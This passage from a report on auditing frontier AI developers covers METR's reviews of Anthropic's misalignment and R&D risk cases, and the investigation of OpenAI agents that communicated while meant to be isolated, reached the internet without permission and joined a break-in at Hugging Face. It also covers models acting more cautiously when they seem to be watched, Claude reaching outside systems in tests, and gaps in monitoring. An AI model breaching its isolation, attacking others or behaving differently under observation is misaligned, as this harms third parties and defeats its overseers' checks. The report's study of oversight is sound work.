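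Parts of AAL-2 were in place on schedule. In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' wishes. This pilot avoided the mistake of looking only at public products, but it covered only one kind of risk, while AAL-2 includes a broader look at company practices. By the middle of the year, companies had shown that they would grant some of the access an AAL-2 audit needs, but there was no profession of auditors to carry one out. AAL-2 auditors are supposed to be accredited, and nobody yet accredits auditors of frontier AI developers.

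AAL-3 looks unlikely by early 2027. Anthropic's decision to let outside evaluators work in its offices is a step towards it, but AAL-3 also requires several accredited auditors, white-box access to every model and years of continuous monitoring. AAL-4 is further away. AVERI's double-blind test of Gemini in August ran one small model on one processor, whereas an AAL-4 audit would need trustworthy records from all of a company's computing hardware. Brundage and colleagues gave both dates on the condition that large investments start soon.

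### METR's review of Anthropic's case on misalignment

A misaligned model pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing such goals. It believed that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that it was very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment in a model. It also relied, with less confidence, on monitoring and other safeguards, which it thought only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had such misalignment.

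METR's review of this argument appeared in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the internal version of the report, which contains material missing from the public one. The reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". They did not test the model, so in this respect the review fell short even of AAL-1, which includes such testing. They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but could not check whether Anthropic had reported the evidence correctly.

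Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

A register that recorded only "METR agrees that the risk is low" would leave out these reasons, which are the most useful part of the review. A company's next model will usually be more capable, so the main reason for thinking the current one safe weakens with each release. The conclusion would have been more likely to last if the safeguards had been the main reason.

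Some examples that Anthropic had removed from the public report also led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public version would therefore have overestimated an important safeguard. Anthropic may have had a good reason for removing them, since a list of what the monitoring misses could help somebody evade it. But outsiders learned that the omission mattered only because METR had read both versions and was free to say so.

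That freedom was conditional, because Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It used neither right, and its comments led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change the conclusions. Even an unused veto can influence reviewers, because those who want to publish have a reason not to provoke it.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three researchers from AI safety organisations to study how the agents had behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published their findings in August, in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

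The researchers had seven agreed questions to answer. Three concerned which models were involved, what instructions the agents had received, and whether the test had encouraged them to misbehave. The other four concerned what the agents did, whether they worked together, how they reasoned, and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between June 26 and July 13. The researchers concluded that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack.

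OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions about the data, so they spent six days there in all. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. On the third they received a much fuller set, which brought the total to about 1,300. According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt later wrote that the researchers' understanding of the incident had "shifted greatly" during this last visit. If the investigation had ended as planned, they might have unknowingly published a mistaken account.

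They also checked whether the fuller set was complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random from a separate record and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had sent them. They estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI had supplied both the transcripts and the separate record, so the check would not have caught a company that had carefully altered both. It is still much better than accepting an assurance that nothing is missing, and auditors of other companies could use it too.

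No human could have read all the transcripts, many of which contained millions of tokens. If the average was one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work for the whole set. The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model.

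One of the AI agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and one described a plainly deceptive action as if it were innocent. The researchers found no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not sure they would have noticed. An auditor with access to a different company's model could have repeated part of the analysis to see whether the results agreed.

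The researchers could not run the model behind the other 95 per cent of the agents. OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" after the incident, an understandable precaution with a model that had just helped to break into another company. This meant the researchers could only read what the model had already written. They could not, for instance, give it the same task with different instructions to find out what had caused its behaviour.

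OpenAI used its right to redact the report. To protect its intellectual property, it allowed only 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, while the researchers' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from the redactions marked in the text.

OpenAI also published its own account of the incident, which drew partly on the investigation. The researchers did not see this account before publication, and their job did not include checking its claims or reviewing OpenAI's plan for preventing another incident. This left out some of the most important questions about the company. Jackson and Ford report that one OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May, and that another found related activity on June 27. The attack took place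 on July 11, and OpenAI took about another week to work out what was happening. The investigation could explain how the agents behaved, but not why the people who had seen warning signs did not stop them. An auditor would need to question managers and read their messages to find that out.

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders, but object that it "got to decide who the investigators were and what they saw". The investigators were more positive, saying that OpenAI had been very forthcoming, that nine of its researchers had spoken to them in some depth, and that the exercise set an excellent precedent.

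The researchers also disclosed that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI apart from the free computing, so it had no fee to protect. But the prospect of future access can encourage an unpaid auditor to be lenient, just as the future fee does in the earlier calculation of when leniency is profitable. A ban on payment would not remove that incentive.

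### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier AI developer. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams.

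The METR team that started at Anthropic in October received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but Amodei has said it could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

METR's standard policy is to take no payment for such assessments. Accenture, a consulting firm, supplies embedded evaluators to Anthropic for a fee. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says that evaluators should own no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it still has a reason to want the contract renewed.

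Anthropic gives two reasons for showing evidence to evaluators instead of publishing it: some of it could help people misuse the models, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared three weeks after the announcement. METR had seen a private version of the report and extensive other internal data, which the October reviewers did not have. It agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

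A companion assessment looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In this one, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This could be a genuine safety reason, because rivals who learned the methods might build dangerous models sooner. The redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration influenced a particular redaction. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

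Redactions removed most of the best evidence from the deeper November assessment but nothing from the lightweight October review. A report without redactions may therefore only mean that the auditors saw little that the company wanted to hide, so readers need to know what access the auditors had before they find the report reassuring.

Redaction does more harm when experts could interpret the evidence differently. METR says that much of what Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Falco and colleagues proposed that auditors publish a verdict while the evidence stays secret. This works badly in such cases because outsiders cannot challenge the auditor's interpretation.

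### Are embedded evaluators independent?

Sharing an office with a company's staff can make an evaluator reluctant to criticise them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors go to staff drinks on Fridays and come to see the employees almost as friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo still thinks that auditors need access to people above all, because an auditor with a million documents and nobody to explain them can't get anything done.

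*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Amodei's comparison with banks is also weak on authority, because a bank cannot remove its government supervisor.

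METR's published work is some evidence on the other side. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR's reviews in October and November also contained unwelcome findings. Anthropic gave METR deeper access after the first of these criticisms, so a company evidently does not always stop inviting an evaluator that criticises it. But nobody knows what a team with no social ties would have written about the same evidence. Anthropic could find out by giving the same material to a second organisation and letting the two publish separately.

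Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. Companies could support both, so that outsiders could dispute the embedded team's conclusions.

### Keeping up with the models

Anthropic's August report described the company's models as of July 15, and METR's review of the misalignment section came out 97 days later. The review did not cover Opus 5, which Anthropic released after July 15. Reviews done this way will always describe a company as it was at an earlier date, even when the reviewer is good.

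Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. An auditor might examine a company's safety culture once or twice a year, review each new model or serious incident as it arises, and use software to monitor settings continuously. The audit report would also list the assumptions behind each conclusion, and the conclusion would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. In the earlier example, the conclusion about the model's safety would lapse as soon as the company loosened the filter.

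This would help with timing, but the amount of material is also growing. When Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had reached outside systems during security tests, it first had AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts and found three. The search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered the omission only in August, because it had to collect material for METR, which had not yet analysed anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts with software, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the software flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

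Models may also behave differently when an auditor is present. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with users who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes showed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, while newer ones no longer did. Embedded evaluators use a company's own equipment, so a model could easily take them for employees and act more cautiously than it would with other users.

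Chiodo suggests sampling what a model does when it does not detect that it is being checked. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this reveals problems only after they have occurred. An auditor could use deliberate tests to look for new dangers and samples of ordinary use to check whether those tests were realistic.

Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators at OpenAI, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" the risk of losing control of AI. Companies do not make structured, standard claims about this risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to pass the tests.

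Auditors could already check to a high standard whether a company followed its own release procedure or protected its model weights as promised, because the criteria are clear. "The risk of catastrophe is low" is a much vaguer criterion, and METR's reviews of it are closer to expert opinions than to financial audits. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop proper standards while it relies on judgements whose evidence nobody else can see. If so, the redactions that protect companies will also delay the development of clearer criteria for auditors.

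## Laws and agreements that call for audits of frontier AI developers

The outside evaluators who examined frontier AI developers in 2026 saw only what the companies agreed to show them. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. A bill in Congress would require the same nationwide, and six companies have promised the White House to hire auditors by the end of December.

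### Compliance and adequacy

Most of these laws and agreements depend on a frontier AI framework, a developer's written plan for preventing catastrophes. The framework describes which dangerous abilities the company tests for, which results count as a warning, and how the company will respond. An auditor can check whether the company followed its framework (compliance) or whether the framework is good enough (adequacy).

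Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model on 200 questions about biological weapons, and to add safeguards if the model gets more than 80 per cent right. A new model scores 70 per cent, so the company releases it without the safeguards. A compliance auditor confirms that the company ran the test and that the model got that score, so the company passes. An adequacy auditor asks whether a model that scores 70 per cent could already help somebody make a biological weapon, in which case the company released a dangerous model even though it kept its promise.

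Compliance is easier to audit because the criteria are already in writing, but the company wrote them. A compliance audit can also penalise a careful company. The same release would have violated the framework if the threshold had been set at 60 per cent, so companies have a reason to promise less. An adequacy audit removes this incentive, but somebody has to decide how safe a system must be. As Cotra pointed out, there is no settled way to measure some of the most serious risks.

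### Illinois: a compliance audit every year

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to put safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, and the first to require an annual independent audit.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit rule to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Act concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a serious risk that a model will contribute to killing or badly injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single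 incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

From January 1, 2028, these companies must publish a framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year. A company that later grows past the threshold has 90 days to hire one. The framework must cover ten topics, including the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of models the company uses only internally. An auditor could object that a framework leaves out security, but because each company sets its own risk thresholds, the auditor would have little basis in the Act for objecting that a threshold is too high.

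The company chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest", require companies to rotate auditors, or mention the sale of other services. The auditor therefore still has a future fee to lose in the earlier calculation of when leniency is profitable. Auditors need no licence, but they must have "demonstrated competence" and experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety.

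The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies, as in the reading rooms described earlier. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test a model.

The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the company's internal controls. It must also disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they saw, which would help readers judge how far to trust its findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it explains why. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general can also request the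 report, but the Act gives them no clear right to an unredacted copy.

An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill listed offences including a developer's failure to have the audit or to follow its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the signed law allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

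These fines are small for companies of this size. The largest fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 per cent of $500 million, which is no more than Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost. A company that cared only about money might skip its first thorough audit and lose no money. But most companies would probably want to avoid the bad publicity, and a lighter audit would cost less than the fine.

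The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its audit requirement begins a year later. Because the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### California and Virginia: deciding who may be an auditor

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that create a system for approving AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one.

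SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government approves to assess AI. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how organisations can apply to become IVOs, what they must be able to do, and when they should lose that status. Reasons for losing it could include conflicts of interest, poor cybersecurity and false statements in an audit report.

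An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. It must not depend on that company for its operations or management. Each year it must report to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. The law does not require it to publish its findings about individual companies.

The agency must also set up working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help write the standards. The engineers know how the systems work, but they would be helping to write the rules for checking their own employers. Including competitors may limit this problem, since no company can shape the rules alone, but all of them might prefer an easy audit.

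The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source. The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version went further and let approved private bodies certify AI models. If somebody sued over an injury, the court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff could show otherwise.

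This would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification without forcing them to, but also a strong reason to find the most lenient certifier. Injured people would have had to prove that the certifier was wrong, perhaps without access to the evidence. Under the final law, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant in court but does not settle the case. This is close to what Falco and colleagues suggested, which was that courts could treat an independent audit as part of reasonable care. Companies have less incentive to be audited, but a victim can still argue that the audit was poor.

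The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists it as Chapter 178 of the year's statutes, and CIO Dive reports that it includes standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, auditors must register before they offer or carry out an AI audit.

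The effect of requiring auditors to register depends heavily on what counts as an audit. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* describes a 2025 version of the bill that defined a "covered audit" as one that a state law required an independent auditor to carry out. If the rule is limited to such audits, journalists and academics can keep testing AI products without registering. A broader rule could stop this kind of testing, which has found many of the worst failures.

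Virginia is at an earlier stage. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) orders a study of whether a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be feasible. IVOs would check AI models and applications against best practices for preventing injury and property damage. The study must also consider how other states assess AI and what the framework would cost. According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), the governor approved the bill, HB 797, on April 8, and it took effect on July 1. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027, but the commission could also conclude that a framework isn't worth the expense.

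### The FRONTIER Act: both kinds of audit

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced by Representative Jay Obernolte, would require compliance audits for large developers and adequacy assessments for the very largest. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as Illinois but measures companies by both revenue and spending over the previous three years:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.
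- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion.

A young company that spends billions on a powerful model but earns little from it could be exempt from the Illinois audit and still need the federal one. Under the bill, the government could later raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them.

The bill's compliance audit follows the Illinois law almost word for word, including the rules on fees and financial interests. The auditor would have a clearer right of access, covering staff, computer systems and documents. The fines would be much larger because each day of a violation counts separately. A company that refused an audit for a year could owe up to $365 million. The first audits would be due a year after the bill became law.

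The very large developers would also have to hire an IVO to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards are adequate. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs. Applicants would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing the risks. Each company could choose its IVO from those with a licence. It would have a year to hire one after the first suitable licence is granted, so a shortage of qualified applicants could delay the scheme.

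The bill defines adequacy as a balance. A company's safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. In a simple form:

expected benefits > probability of catastrophe × harm it would cause

Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and could cause a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. The safeguards are adequate if the chance of catastrophe is below 2 per cent a year. An IVO that estimates the chance at 1 per cent would approve the company, while one that estimates it at 3 per cent would not, and neither could prove the other wrong with present methods.

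The definition also allows more risk when a model is more useful. If the benefits doubled to $40 billion, a 3 per cent annual chance of a trillion-dollar disaster would become acceptable. Many people would reject that trade-off, especially if the benefits went mostly to the company's customers and the harm fell on everyone. Regulators could make the test more consistent by publishing standard methods for estimating risks, but they would still have to decide whose benefits count.

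Some of the bill's other rules deal well with problems in earlier audits. An IVO would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not press for a milder draft before officials saw it. The IVO would report at least every six months and describe any limits on its access. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable conclusion, the IVO would have seven days to say so. The government could order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' measurements. Officials could also see the full report and challenge redactions that seemed too broad.

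A company has 14 days to explain how it will carry out the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO then gives an opinion on whether the response is enough. The bill's fines are mainly for breaking these procedures, with no specific fine for a company that responds on time but does too little, although regulations could make some corrections compulsory. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. The first order would last up to 45 days, and a company that disobeyed could pay $10 million a day.

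IVOs would have mixed incentives. The government must revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turns out not to have adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had warned about the problem and recommended a suitable correction. This rewards frank reports. But people harmed in a catastrophe could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they would need especially strong evidence. Few organisations could afford the risk of a billion-dollar claim without some protection, but this much protection means that an IVO that was merely careless could lose its licence without having to pay damages to the people harmed. Falco and colleagues, by contrast, wanted the auditor to provide a liability shield for the public.

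### The White House accord

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with the White House that contained four commitments but no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies later agreed deadlines with the government's AI task force, and that the White House published them on December 3.

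By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical safety controls. It should have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. There is no deadline for finishing an audit.

Under this schedule, the companies can hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due, but an auditor needs criteria before starting work. A company could use that month to agree on access and security arrangements with its auditor. It could also let the auditor influence the standards, but the auditor would then be checking rules it had helped to write.

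The published deadlines do not specify what the auditor should examine, what access it should get or whether anyone outside the company will see the report. A company could keep its promise either by signing a contract on December 31 for a brief review of documents or by inviting several well-funded teams to test its most powerful unreleased model.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points to a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells the accredited AI assurance the article discusses and would benefit if the government required accredited auditors. The question is still a good one, because the published deadlines set no qualifications for the auditors.

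### Outside evaluators under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. Companies may do the evaluation themselves.

Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply, but it has further requirements. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders test these models too, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or the company has searched for a suitable evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help train more.

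These external evaluators assess a model and its risks. They do not have to audit the whole company or certify that it followed its framework, although their results can help the EU's AI Office do so. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the office held on the qualifications and independence evaluators need. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to enlarge the market for these evaluations through grants and competitions, and to consider expanding their own capacity to test models.

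### The measures against Raji and colleagues' five choices

Raji and colleagues' five design choices show where the measures differ. Virginia is missing from the table because it has only ordered a study.

| Measure | Target and scope | Independence | Access | Professional standards | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue; compliance | Company chooses and pays; fee cannot depend on result | Necessary documents and other materials | Proven competence; no licence | Redacted report within 30 days; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
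| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Large developers; compliance | Same as Illinois | Documents, staff and systems | Proven competence; no licence | Redacted report within 30 days; fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO (bill) | Very large developers; adequacy | Company chooses from licensed IVOs | Documents, staff and systems | Federal licence | Report to government at least every six months; redacted copy published; possible suspension of a model |
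| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No developer has to be audited | Company can choose and pay; fee cannot depend on result | Left to the contract | State approval and a register | Audit can serve as evidence in court |
| White House accord | Six companies; scope not given in the published deadlines | Company hires the auditor | Not given | Not given | Review by a board committee; no fines |
| EU code of practice | Signatories' riskiest models; tests of the model | Company appoints the evaluator | Enough to test the model | Suitable qualifications | Results inform the company's report to the AI Office |

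In every row of the table, the company chooses the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists complained in September 2026 that safety claims about AI rested entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors they had selected. The new laws would still let companies select their assessors. None of them adopts random assignment of auditors or payment from a central fund, the remedies best supported by the evidence from Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act comes closest to providing a substitute, because its licences and repeat assessments could deter auditors from being lenient.

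### What supporters and critics expect

Supporters often compare AI auditors with accountants. The Transparency Coalition, which advised on the Illinois bill and testified for the California ones, argues that audit firms stake their reputation on every set of accounts. It cites the collapse of Arthur Andersen after Enron, although the risk to its reputation had not made Andersen careful enough. Audits can also benefit the companies being audited. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face in July, will be able to tell customers and governments that an outsider is checking its safety work.

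The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American campaign group, is more cautious. In *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), it accepts that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring a wider range of expertise. But it adds that tests often fail to measure what their designers intended, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise.

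The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, ignore the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The new measures guard against these failures unevenly.

The Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act cover the causes of risk fairly well, because both include models that a company uses only internally. They do badly on everyday harm, since a chatbot that gave thousands of people poor medical advice, or software that unfairly rejected them for jobs, would not count as a catastrophic risk. CDT cites New York City's law on hiring software as a rule too narrow to change much. Legislators may have good reason to start with catastrophes, but an audit under these laws is not evidence that a product treats people fairly.

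On the last condition, California improved its bill by dropping the presumption that certified developers had been careful. The FRONTIER Act's protection for IVOs is harder to judge, because it could bring more auditors into the field or leave victims with nobody to sue if the developer goes bankrupt.

Critics also fear that the industry will capture its auditors in ways the laws don't cover. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator whose main donor has invested in the company it is evaluating. Before the report is finished, the company offers the evaluator a job that comes with shares. Illinois bars financial interests between the company and the audit organisation, but it is unclear whether the donor's investment or the job offer would count. The FRONTIER Act would make IVOs report their funding and check their staff's independence, so regulators could close both gaps. Bak-Coleman adds that the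 AI Evaluator Forum's standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a company's competitor but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them; a competitor with that control could use an audit to damage the company or learn its secrets.

Developers with billions in revenue should easily be able to afford an audit. Complying with different rules in several states could be a greater burden, and Levi and colleagues describe a "patchwork" of state laws. California's agency is supposed to accept work done for similar requirements where practicable. Illinois must let companies follow an equivalent federal law instead, if that law also requires independent audits. If more states adopt provisions like these, one good audit could satisfy all of those states.

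### Should a federal law override the states?

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from regulating frontier developers' catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office says the act targets the laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases, so New York City's hiring law would probably stay in force.

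State politicians say they acted because Congress had not. At the signing in Illinois, Pritzker blamed the delay on politicians "captive to special interests" that profit from an unregulated industry, according to Capitol News Illinois. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the Office of Sen. McNerney similarly called Washington "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

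On paper, the federal bill offers more than the laws it would replace. It keeps nearly all of Illinois's audit requirements, adds a judgement of adequacy and raises the fines. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce its rules. A single national system would also make better use of the few qualified auditors.

However, the states would give up existing rules for ones that federal officials still have to write. If the override took effect before the federal audits began, companies might have no audit duty for a year or more. A later administration could also license weak IVOs or raise the thresholds, and states could not respond by requiring stricter audits. Congress could avoid the gap by letting each state rule lapse only when its federal replacement is working, and could treat the federal audit as a minimum that states may exceed. Letting states exceed the minimum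 would bring back some of the patchwork of state rules, which is what the companies most want to avoid.
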